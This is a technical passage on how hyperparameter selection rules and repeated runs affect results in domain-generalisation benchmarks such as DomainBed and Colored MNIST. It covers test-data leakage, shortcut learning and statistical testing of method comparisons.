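Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented three rules in DomainBed, their software and collection of datasets for comparing methods. They split every environment into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). Let A, B and C be the training environments and D the test environment, with subscript 1 for the large part and 2 for the small part. Let acc(h, T → V) be the accuracy on data V of a model trained on data T with hyperparameters h. Each rule chooses the h that maximises a different quantity:

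Training-environment validation: acc(h, A₁B₁C₁ → A₂B₂C₂)

Leave-one-environment-out selection: ⅓ · [acc(h, B₁C₁ → A₁) + acc(h, A₁C₁ → B₁) + acc(h, A₁B₁ → C₁)]

Oracle model selection: acc(h, A₁B₁C₁ → D₂)

The reported score is always acc(h, A₁B₁C₁ → D₁), the accuracy in the test environment of a model trained on all the training environments.

Training-environment validation assumes that test examples follow a similar distribution to training examples. Leave-one-environment-out selection assumes that training and test environments come from one population, and that the goal is good average performance over it. Oracle model selection needs neither assumption, but it needs labelled data from the test environment, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. Its results still indicate how much a better selection rule could improve performance.

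With unlimited access to the test environment, one could train on it, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one query per hyperparameter setting, at the final checkpoint, for a total of 20 queries for each method and test environment. They tried limiting the number of test examples instead, but the results varied too much. In an earlier preprint, they mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy, a technique from differential privacy that makes it safer to reuse a validation set.

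Even 20 queries can raise a score. If 20 trained models differ only by luck, and their accuracies in the test environment have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will average 3.7 points above the mean. Evaluating on D₁ instead of D₂ doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that happens to suit the test environment will do well on both parts. Methods whose results vary most benefit most. The query limit can also make oracle scores too low, since a method may need more than 20 trials to find a good setting.

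### DomainBed's comparison with ERM

The DomainBed paper exists in two versions with different results. The July 2020 preprint compares nine methods and reports on 45,900 trained networks. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 compares fourteen methods and reports on 58,000. Numbers in this section come from the preprint unless the text names the ICLR version.

The preprint's methods include ERM, IRM and a form of group DRO that gives more weight to environments with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG uses meta-learning to prepare a model for new environments. The other four, CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, are designed to give features the same distribution in every environment. The ICLR version adds VREx and four others.

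Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each environment in turn as the test environment. For each method and test environment, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied all three rules to them. They used a small convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the other datasets. The table gives ERM's average accuracy under each rule.

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle selection |
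|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colour correlations | 70,000 | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 70,000 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 10,729 | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 4 visual styles | 9,991 | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| OfficeHome | 4 visual styles | 15,588 | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 24,788 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
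| DomainNet | 6 visual styles | 586,575 | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | | | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Oracle selection raised ERM's average by about two points, and nearly all of the gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. The selection rule made little difference on most other datasets.

The paper's best-known result is that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. We check this for both versions in the next table.

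| Version and rule | ERM | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, training-environment validation | 67.0% | CORAL, 67.2% | 0.2 |
| Preprint, leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | MMD, 64.7% | 0.9 |
| Preprint, oracle selection | 68.9% | MMD, 69.4% | 0.5 |
| ICLR, training-environment validation | 66.6% | CORAL, 67.5% | 0.9 |
| ICLR, leave-one-environment-out | 63.2% | CORAL, 65.0% | 1.8 |
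| ICLR, oracle selection | 68.7% | CORAL, 69.2% | 0.5 |

The ICLR version repeats the claim for all three selection rules, but CORAL's 1.8-point lead under leave-one-environment-out selection contradicts it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but they repeated the study only three times, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of a point or two.

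ERM also did better than most earlier papers had suggested. On PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and Rotated MNIST, the preprint's ERM beat the best published results by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Much of this gain came from the larger network. In the ICLR version, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, and data augmentation added 0.5. Some methods in earlier papers may therefore have appeared better than ERM only because the baseline was weak. By the ICLR version, a newer method called RSC had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, higher than ERM's 85.5%.

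The result is much weaker evidence about shortcuts than about generalisation to new image styles. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets built so that the correlation between a feature and the label changes. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, most of the methods also have settings that make them behave like ERM. For example, IRM's search range for λ ran from 0.1 to 100,000. When the shortcut improves validation accuracy, a search over this range will tend to choose a model that uses it. On Colored MNIST, we would therefore expect IRM to tie with ERM under training-environment validation even if IRM worked perfectly at the right λ.

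### What an equal search budget controls

Giving every method 20 trials prevents a common unfairness, where researchers tune their own method for weeks and run the baseline once. But some methods are still more likely than others to reach their best performance in those trials. If a method works well in 10% of its search space, 20 random draws have an 88% chance of landing there at least once. If it works well in only 2%, the chance is 33%. Methods with extra hyperparameters are more likely to work well in only a small part of their search space, so the comparison favours methods that are easy to tune.

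This is reasonable if the goal is to advise practitioners, who also have limited budgets. To find out what a method can do, one should plot its score against the number of trials. The ICLR version reports two points on this curve for ERM on PACS.

| Selection rule | 20 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 83.0% | 84.4% |
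| Oracle selection | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Running five times as many trials did not improve the results under training-environment validation, but it did raise the oracle-selected score. The larger search had therefore found better models that training-environment validation did not select. This check covers only ERM, and the outcome could differ for a method such as IRM, whose results depend heavily on λ.

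The number of trials also doesn't reflect how much computation each trial takes. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) estimate in *ERM++* that DIWA, which averages the weights of many networks, takes 60 runs and about 15 times the computation of a short version of their own baseline. A fair comparison should report both the number of trials and the total computation.

### Stronger ERM baselines

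ERM++ still minimises average error on the pooled training data, but it changes several things that DomainBed kept fixed. It trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then trains again on the training and validation data together. It starts from better pretrained weights and averages the network's weights over the course of training. It also makes smaller changes to how training begins and how the network normalises its features.

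Teterwak and colleagues report average accuracies of 68.9% for ERM++ and 64.2% for ERM on the five DomainBed datasets that are not versions of MNIST, both with a ResNet-50. The best earlier combination of methods, MIRO with SWAD, had reached 68.1%. Adding DIWA improved ordinary ERM by 3.8 points but ERM++ by only 0.4, so ERM++ already provides most of DIWA's benefit, possibly because both average weights. Removing weight averaging from ERM++ lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points, more than removing any other component.

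The comparison is not entirely even. With the older pretrained weights that most of the competing methods used, ERM++ scored 67.6%, half a percentage point below MIRO with SWAD. Teterwak and colleagues selected each training run's checkpoint without test data, but they appear to have used test-environment accuracy to decide which pretrained weights to recommend, since they compared four sets of weights by average accuracy on the benchmark. This is common in method development, and a benchmark can prevent it only by keeping some environments unpublished.

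ERM++ has raised the standard a new method must meet under diversity shift. It has not shown that ERM can overcome a shortcut, because the comparison left out Colored MNIST. More thorough training on that dataset would bring ERM closer to always predicting from colour.

### Why leave-one-environment-out selection fails on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, IRM's average accuracy was 51.8% with training-environment validation, 36.3% with leave-one-environment-out selection and 70.2% with oracle selection. ERM averaged 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% respectively. The accuracies in each test environment explain these averages. Each column gives the share of test examples whose colour agrees with the label, and the models were trained on the other two environments.

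| Method and rule | 90% agreement | 80% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-environment validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| IRM, training-environment validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| ERM, leave-one-environment-out | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| IRM, leave-one-environment-out | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| ERM, oracle selection | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| IRM, oracle selection | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

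Only the last column tests whether models rely on colour, the intended shortcut. In the other two, the training data include the environment with the reversed correlation, so colour agrees with the label in about half of the pooled examples and ERM learns shape. In the last column, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples, and both methods follow colour under training-environment validation. Oracle selection found an IRM model that scored 65.2%, so at least one of the 20 trials used a good setting, but the other selection rules did not choose it.

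Leave-one-environment-out selection tests each setting on an environment that the model has not seen, but it fails here because there are only two training environments. Holding one out leaves a single environment, in which colour, or its opposite, is always a better predictor than shape. IRM then has no environments to compare, so even a large λ does not steer the model towards shape. The next table gives the leave-one-environment-out scores of three idealised models.

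| Test environment | Training environments | Colour, as learned from one environment | Shape | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90%, 80% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 80%, 10% | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 90%, 10% | 10% | 75% | 50% |

In the first row, colour is positively correlated with the label in both training environments. A model that learns colour in one scores well in the other, so the rule selects a model that relies on colour, and test accuracy is 10%.

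In the second row, a model trained on the 80% environment predicts from colour and has about 10% accuracy in the 10% environment. A model trained on the 10% environment learns the opposite colour rule and has about 20% accuracy in the 80% environment, so the average is 15%. A model that used shape would score 75%, but no hyperparameter setting produces one from either environment alone. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the selection rule picks that one. Results in the ICLR version support this explanation. ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% in the 90% and 80% environments, which is chance. The selected models had apparently learned almost nothing, perhaps because the selection rule chose checkpoints from the very start of training. The same network with ordinary settings, trained on both environments, would have scored above 70%.

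Adding training environments does not necessarily solve the problem. If colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three environments, a colour model would average 80% accuracy over the held-out environments and still beat a shape model. Leave-one-environment-out selection needs at least one held-out environment in which the shortcut fails badly, and the remaining environments must still vary enough for the training method to work. In the linear problems where IRM needs d + 1 environments for d spurious dimensions, this selection rule needs d + 2 because it holds one out.

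### Validation data with a weaker correlation

A benchmark can set aside an environment for validation, separate from the training and test environments. WILDS does this for several of its datasets. With slides from five hospitals, one could train on three, choose hyperparameters on the fourth and test on the fifth.

This works only if the validation environment satisfies the same inequality as a well-specified test environment. On Colored MNIST, colour would have to agree with the label in fewer than 75% of the validation examples.

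Selecting hyperparameters on a labelled environment where the correlation is weak can also make comparisons with ERM unfair, because that environment is valuable training data. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added a training environment with 20% colour agreement, ERM's accuracy doubled. A method that uses such an environment for selection should therefore be compared with ERM trained on all available environments, including that one.

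When no such environment exists, one can try to weaken the correlation in the existing validation data. Li and colleagues first train a network to predict which training environment an example came from, using its label and a representation of its image. On Colored MNIST, the useful information in the image is colour, because a red digit with label 1 is more likely to come from the 90% environment and a red digit with label 0 from the 80% environment. They then pair each validation example with one that has a similar representation but a different label. If the pairing is perfect, both examples have the same colour, and a model that relies only on colour is right about exactly one of them.

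The table gives accuracy in the environment with 10% colour agreement. The oracle-selected scores come from the ICLR version of the DomainBed paper.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Balanced validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 30.7% | 28.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 40.1% | 58.5% |
| VREx | 10.2% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| C-DANN | 10.2% | 45.9% | 33.8% |

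All five methods improved by at least 20 points with no change to their training. Three did better than under oracle selection, probably because Li and colleagues could choose checkpoints from any point in training, while DomainBed's oracle selection was limited to the last one. The results for IRM, VREx and C-DANN vary considerably between repetitions, with standard errors of 5 to 11 points.

These scores are the best evidence that selection, and not only training, limits how well methods perform on Colored MNIST, but no method came close to 75%. Balancing the training batches in the same way raised ERM to 69.7%, so researchers who can identify the shortcut well enough to balance the validation data gain more by also balancing the training data. The procedure depends on the shortcut's strength varying between the training environments. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of examples in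 both environments, it would not help to predict the environment, and the pairing would not account for it.

### Validation with and without group labels

If the validation examples have labels for the spurious feature, researchers can choose the hyperparameter setting with the highest worst-group accuracy. This works even when the correlation is as strong in the validation set as in training, because a model that relies on the shortcut does poorly on the groups where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

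Accuracy on the worst group is hard to estimate because that group is often tiny. Holding back a random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would leave about 11 waterbirds on land for validation. If a model's true accuracy on them were 60%, the standard error of the estimate would be 15 points, and choosing the best of 20 trials would be mostly luck. Collecting more examples of the rare group for validation solves this, but it raises the same fairness question as a separate validation environment, since those examples could also be used for training.

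Many methods are advertised as needing no group labels for training. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that selecting their hyperparameters still relies on unrealistic assumptions about the validation data, and shows that changing the shift in those data can affect how the methods perform. It also shows that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations present. A model can therefore have high worst-group accuracy and still rely on an unlabelled shortcut.

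*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network without group labels and saves many checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it freezes everything except the last layer, refits that layer on group-balanced validation data, and measures worst-group accuracy. It then keeps the checkpoint and refitted layer with the highest worst-group accuracy. It selects after refitting because a network may have learned good features even if its original last layer uses them badly, and because this evaluates the model that will be deployed. Average worst-group accuracy rose to 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. However, the validation data now help to fit the final model as well as to choose it, so comparing ProME with a method that has no group labels would be misleading.

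Without group labels, one can select hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy, which needs only the class labels. It is one of the selection criteria in SubpopBench, a benchmark for changes in group proportions. It can help when a shortcut causes most of its errors in one class, as in CelebA, where models tend to misclassify blond men as not blond and so have lower accuracy on the blond class. It cannot help on Colored MNIST, where a model that relies on colour correctly classifies about 85% of the examples in each class.

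### Criteria that depend on the method or the dataset

Some researchers choose hyperparameters by measuring the method's own training objective, including its penalty, on validation data. This can help them decide when to stop training, but not how heavily to weight the penalty. IRMv1's objective is the loss plus λ times a quantity that is never negative, so its minimum cannot fall as λ rises. Comparing settings by this objective would favour the smallest λ, which is closest to ERM.

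Researchers can also choose hyperparameters on a different dataset and then keep them fixed, an option Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute to the VREx paper. This leaves the test environment untouched and lets them tune on a dataset with a known shortcut. It works only if good settings carry over between datasets, which depends on how closely related the datasets are.

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) choose the training method itself before training any model on the new task. They built many datasets with known mixtures of spurious correlation, class imbalance and imbalance in the spurious feature, and recorded how five simple methods performed on each. They then trained a small network to predict, from a dataset's properties, which methods would come within five points of the best worst-group error. On datasets not used to train the network, following its recommendations gave lower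 error than using any single method for all of them.

This supports the view that DomainBed's averages hide real differences between methods, because different methods suit different shifts. The approach is limited as a selection rule because most of the experiments assume labels for the spurious feature, which are needed to measure the strength of the correlation. It also only chooses between methods, such as ERM and group DRO, so someone still has to choose the hyperparameters of the recommended method.

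### Predicting accuracy without labels

Unlabelled data from the new environment are often available even when labels are not. Several techniques use these data to estimate a model's accuracy, so in principle one could train 20 models and keep the one with the highest estimate. Average thresholded confidence, for instance, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's validation accuracy. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data.

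In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such techniques on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance. A value of 1 means the technique ranks the models in the right order, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true order, and −1 means its ranking reverses the true order.

| Dataset | Type of shift | Mean over ten techniques | Techniques above 0.7 |
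|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image corruption | 0.746 | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.705 | 9 |
| PACS | New visual styles | 0.553 | 5 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.059 | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 0.042 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Worst group | −0.248 | 1 |

The techniques fail on the three datasets with a strong spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident in the affected groups, where their accuracy is low. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond. No single technique avoids the problem. For example, the difference between average confidence on the new data and on the validation data had a rank correlation of 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert.

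Part of the failure may come from the test sets. Each contains only one group, such as waterbirds on land, so every example has the same label. One technique in the study, confidence optimal transport, predicts low accuracy when the predicted labels on the new data are distributed differently from the true labels in the validation data. On a test set containing only waterbirds, a perfect model would predict "waterbird" every time, and the technique would wrongly predict low accuracy for it. Its rank correlation on Waterbirds was −0.960, meaning it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order.

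Yu and colleagues checked whether single-class test sets caused the failure. They ran five techniques that don't need a variety of labels on single classes of PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups, and the mean rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. For the same five techniques, the mean is 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. This is good evidence that spurious correlations cause the failure for these five. The check did not include confidence optimal transport, so single-class test sets may be enough to explain that technique's failure.

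The study compared networks with different architectures and pretraining, and the techniques might do better or worse at ranking hyperparameter settings for a single network. Until someone shows that the techniques work for this purpose, they are a poor choice for shortcut benchmarks. They also use inputs from the test environment, which most other methods do not have.

### Choosing and disclosing a rule

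Before running a search, one can check a selection rule by applying it to models whose behaviour is known. The rule has to rank a model that ignores the spurious feature above one that uses only that feature. The table shows this check for Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of examples in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment.

| Selection criterion | Colour only | Shape only | Same answer every time |
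|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 85% | 75% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Separate environment with uninformative colour | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Oracle selection | 10% | 75% | 50% |

The first three criteria fail the check, so a search that uses any of them cannot show whether a method avoids the shortcut. On other datasets, the pure-shortcut reference and the oracle baseline can replace the idealised models.

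The choice of selection method depends on what data would be available in practice. A separate labelled environment in which the correlation is weak is the simplest option, provided that ERM may also train on it. Worst-group accuracy is suitable if the spurious feature is labelled and each group has enough examples. Leave-one-environment-out selection may work if there are several training environments and the correlation breaks in at least one of them. Balanced validation is worth trying if the training environments differ only in the strength of the correlation. If none of these is possible, training-environment validation accurately reflects what a practitioner could do, but a poor score may be due to the selection rule.

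Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that whoever proposes a method should also specify how to choose its hyperparameters, because a method nobody can tune without test data is incomplete. Ideally, a paper reports each method's results under its own selection rule and under one rule common to all methods. If a method outperforms the others only under its own rule, the improvement may come from the rule. Applying that rule to ERM can show whether it does.

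For each method, a benchmark report should state:

1. which environments supplied labelled data for training and which for selection;
2. whether the method used group labels, how many, and whether they affected the fitted model or only the choice between models;
3. whether it used unlabelled inputs from the test environment;
4. the search ranges, the number of trials and the total computation;
5. whether the rule chose among checkpoints or only among final models;
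6. how many times anyone consulted test-environment accuracy, including while designing the method.

Scores are comparable only if the methods' hyperparameters were chosen with the same information. In the hardest Colored MNIST environment, IRM with oracle selection scored 65.2% and ERM with training-environment validation scored 10.0%, an apparent advantage of 55 points. When both methods used oracle selection, ERM scored 30.0%, so 20 of those points came from giving only IRM access to the test environment.

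## Estimating variance by repeating the whole pipeline

Even with a fair selection rule, running the same search twice gives different scores, because almost every step involves chance. *Full-pipeline repetition* means rerunning everything, including selection, with new data samples, splits, hyperparameter draws and initial weights. The spread of the resulting scores shows how large the gap between two methods must be to count as evidence of a real difference.

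### What a new training seed leaves out

Many papers repeat only the final training run, with a new random seed. The table shows what that covers.

| Source of randomness | Does a new training seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes |
| Order of the training examples | Yes |
| Dropout and random data augmentation | Yes |
| Hyperparameter draws | No |
| Split into training and validation data | No |
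| Sample of examples from each environment | No |
| Choice of environments | No |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured most of these sources on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment prediction. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches per search method, and on average these added about as much variance as the initial weights. Changing only the training seed therefore leaves out the variance from resampling the data.

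Much of the variance from resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model's true accuracy is a and the test set has N independent examples, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/N). For a = 70%, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.5 with 10,000. The formula roughly matched the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues observed on their three classification tasks.

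Their test data came from the same distribution as their training data, so the ranking of the sources may differ on a shortcut benchmark. For instance, Teney and colleagues' ten networks for tissue slides differed only in pretraining seed and had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

### The procedure

One repetition consists of five steps.

1. Draw a new sample of data in every environment. For a synthetic problem, run the equations again, random parameters included. For a fixed dataset, resample the examples within each environment, and make sure that no example ends up in both the training and the held-out data.
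2. Make a new split into training and validation data.
3. Draw new hyperparameter settings and train a model with each, using new initial weights and a new order of examples.
4. Apply the selection rule and keep one model.
5. Record that model's score in the test environment.

A repetition with 20 trials produces one score, not 20. After n repetitions with scores x₁ to xₙ, compute the mean m, the standard deviation s and the standard error SE:

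m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

s = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) )

SE = s / √n

The standard deviation measures how much the scores of single repetitions differ, and it stays about the same however many repetitions we run. More repetitions do shrink the standard error, which measures how precisely we know the mean. Scores of 60%, 66% and 72% have a mean of 66%, a standard deviation of 6 points and a standard error of 3.5 points.

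With many repetitions, the measured mean falls within one standard error of the true mean about two-thirds of the time, according to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh. With three repetitions and normally distributed scores, this happens only 58% of the time, because s is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean for three repetitions, 2.26 for ten and 2.01 for fifty. In the example above, the interval runs from 51% to 81%.

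Resampling a fixed dataset more often reduces the uncertainty about performance on that dataset, but it cannot remove the error that comes from the dataset being one finite sample.

### What ± means in two benchmarks

Aubin and colleagues repeated their entire process 50 times, including data sampling, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated theirs three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and splits. Both groups used 20 hyperparameter trials, but the ± sign in their tables stands for different quantities.

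Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that the number after their ± is a standard error. Aubin and colleagues do not define theirs, but it must be a standard deviation. They report an error of 0.35 ± 0.22 for ANDMask on the small-margin problem. If 0.22 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 0.22 × √50, or 1.56, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. The standard error is 0.22 / √50, or 0.03.

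DomainBed's standard errors are also slightly too small. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on DomainBed's code, and its copy of the reporting script divides by n instead of n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. This hardly matters for 50 repetitions, but for three it makes the standard deviation 18% too low. If DomainBed's published tables came from the same formula, a 95% confidence interval extends 5.3 times the printed ± on either side of the mean. For Aubin and colleagues' tables, the factor is 0.28.

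The number of repetitions limits how small a difference a study can detect. ERM's error on the small-margin problem was 0.48 ± 0.09, which is 0.13 higher than ANDMask's. With 50 repetitions, the standard error of that difference is √((0.22² + 0.09²)/50), or 0.034, so the difference is nearly four standard errors. With three repetitions, the standard error would have been 0.14, which is too large to tell the methods apart.

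The linear problems make 50 repetitions affordable. DomainBed's preprint already needed 45,900 trained networks for three, so 50 would have taken 765,000.

### How much variance selection adds

Model selection can be unstable. DANN, which trains a network to hide which environment an example came from, scored 51.5% ± 0.3 on Colored MNIST with training-environment validation and 29.0% ± 7.7 with leave-one-environment-out selection. Both methods used the same 20 hyperparameter settings per test environment, trained on the same data, so the additional spread comes from which setting was selected.

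Multiplying the second standard error by √3 gives a standard deviation of 13 points, or 16 with the n − 1 formula. Two repetitions at about 38% and one at about 10% would produce these figures, so a single unlucky selection could cause most of the spread. The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus about 40 points.

Three repetitions also give a poor estimate of the spread. For normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. With fifty repetitions, the range is 0.8 to 1.2 times. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran their experiments for the ICLR version of their study, DANN's mean score under leave-one-environment-out selection rose by 12 points to 40.7%, and its standard error fell by more than two-thirds to 2.3 points. The software had also changed, but chance alone could explain a difference of this size.

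A small standard error is not necessarily a good sign. DANN's 51.5% result varies little across repeats because training-environment validation reliably selects models that rely on colour whenever colour helps predict the label in the training data.

### What happens when the hyperparameters stay fixed

A common shortcut is to run one search and retrain the chosen setting several times. Every run then shares whatever luck the search had. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean of k such runs as

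Var(m) = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · v

Here v is the variance of a single score and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share the fixed choices. When each repetition includes its own search, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. Otherwise the second term approaches ρv as k grows, so additional runs cannot remove it.

Suppose a single score has a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ is 0.3. The mean of ten independent repetitions would have a standard error of 0.63 points. If the ten runs share one search, the standard error is 1.22 points. The usual formula would give about 0.53 because the runs resemble each other, so the paper's error bar would be less than half as wide as it should be.

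Bouthillier and colleagues tested this with up to 100 runs. When only the initial weights changed, 100 runs were at best as informative as two full repetitions. When only the data splits changed, they were as informative as two to ten full repetitions. Randomising everything except the hyperparameter search made them as informative as two to 100, depending on the task, with no additional compute. One hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for one search and 100 retrained models.

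### How many runs a two-point lead requires

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods for inputs that combine, for example, video and sound. One of their datasets, HAC, shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions, and each kind of performer serves as the test environment in turn. This setup tests generalisation to new visual styles more than reliance on a shortcut, but the same statistical reasoning applies.

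With video and sound, the best method, MOOSA, averaged 70.95% and ERM 68.93%, with standard deviations over three seeds of 1.26 and 1.59. The reliability of this 2.02-point lead depends on its size relative to the standard error of the difference, which shrinks with more runs, so a two-point lead could be reliable after fifty runs. Dong and colleagues instead compare the lead with the standard deviations, and call it marginal because they are of similar size.

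This calculation assumes independent runs and normally distributed scores, with a standard deviation of 1.59 points for both methods. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 1.59 × √(2/3), or 1.30 points. A t-test at the 5% level requires a lead of 2.78 standard errors, or 3.6 points, so three runs per method are too few to distinguish the two.

The number of runs per method needed to detect a true lead d is approximately

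n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With s = 1.59 and d = 2.02, n is 9.7, so each method needs about ten runs, or eleven to account for the uncertainty in estimating s. With three runs, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size is less than one in four.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the inputs. If MOOSA's true lead were one point, each method would need about 40 runs. The standard deviation is also uncertain, partly because it comes from only three seeds. ERM's 1.59 equals the average of its standard deviations in the three test environments (1.78, 1.71 and 1.29), which suggests that Dong and colleagues averaged them. The standard deviation of the average accuracy is lower than this unless the three results are perfectly correlated.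 If they vary independently, it is 0.93 for ERM and 0.76 for MOOSA. The published lead would then just pass the t-test, and about five runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Dong and colleagues ran each search once and then varied only the seed, so their standard deviations exclude the variance from selection and data splits. If the standard deviation were twice as large, estimating the mean with the same precision would take four times as many runs.

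### Paired comparisons

If one repetition happens to draw an easy test sample, every method scores higher on it. Comparing the methods within each repetition removes this shared luck. To do this, give all methods the same data samples and splits in repetition 1, new ones in repetition 2, and so on, then compute the standard error from the differences. The standard deviation of a difference is

s_diff = √( s_A² + s_B² − 2 · r · s_A · s_B )

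where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing, although their appendix mistakenly gives the unpaired value as s_A + s_B instead of √(s_A² + s_B²). If r is 0.5 and the methods have equal standard deviations, pairing halves the number of repetitions. Sharing the seed for the initial weights helps little when the methods use different networks, but does no harm.

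Dong and colleagues publish each method's rank under every seed. MOOSA came second, second and first, while ERM came sixth, fifth and seventh. If the two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other under all three seeds with a probability of 1 in 4, so the ranks are weaker evidence than they appear, even though they separate the methods more clearly than the overlapping standard deviations do. A test that only counts wins needs at least six repetitions to reach the 5% level. The accuracy under each seed would allow a stronger paired test, because it would show the size of the differences.

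Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test based on P(A > B), the probability that method A beats method B in a single paired run. They estimate it by the share of pairs that A wins and resample the pairs to get a confidence interval. They declare A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. For a true probability of 0.75, they calculate that 29 pairs keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate at 5%.

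In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements, while the test of P(A > B), with 50 runs per method, missed about 30%. But the test's requirement for the upper end of the interval is weak, since an imprecise study has a wide interval and meets it more easily. A method that wins 65% of the time could pass. Reporting the whole interval is therefore better than reporting only whether the method passed.

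### Comparing many methods at once

MOOSA also scored the highest of eight specialised methods, and luck usually raises the highest of several noisy scores. If all eight were exactly as good as ERM and their three-run means had a standard error of 0.92 points, the highest mean would still average 1.3 points above their true accuracy. Much of a two-point lead could therefore come from picking the winner after seeing the results.

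The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For eight comparisons with ERM, 5% becomes 0.625%, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.73, and the number of runs rises from ten to sixteen per method. If only one method is of interest, naming it before the experiment makes the correction unnecessary. Another option is to choose a candidate from the first set of runs and test it against ERM on new ones.

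DomainBed shows why correcting for multiple comparisons matters. The ICLR version's finding that no method improved significantly on ERM presumably refers to averages over datasets. On OfficeHome alone, with training-environment validation, CORAL scored 68.7% ± 0.3 and ERM 66.5% ± 0.3. Even with corrected standard errors, an ordinary t-test gives this difference a p-value of about 0.013. But DomainBed compared thirteen methods with ERM on that dataset, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.004. CORAL's lead is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms ERM on OfficeHome, though it is a good reason to run a larger comparison there.

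When many methods have similar scores, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method within the noise of the best one, instead of bolding only the top score.

### Results with two peaks

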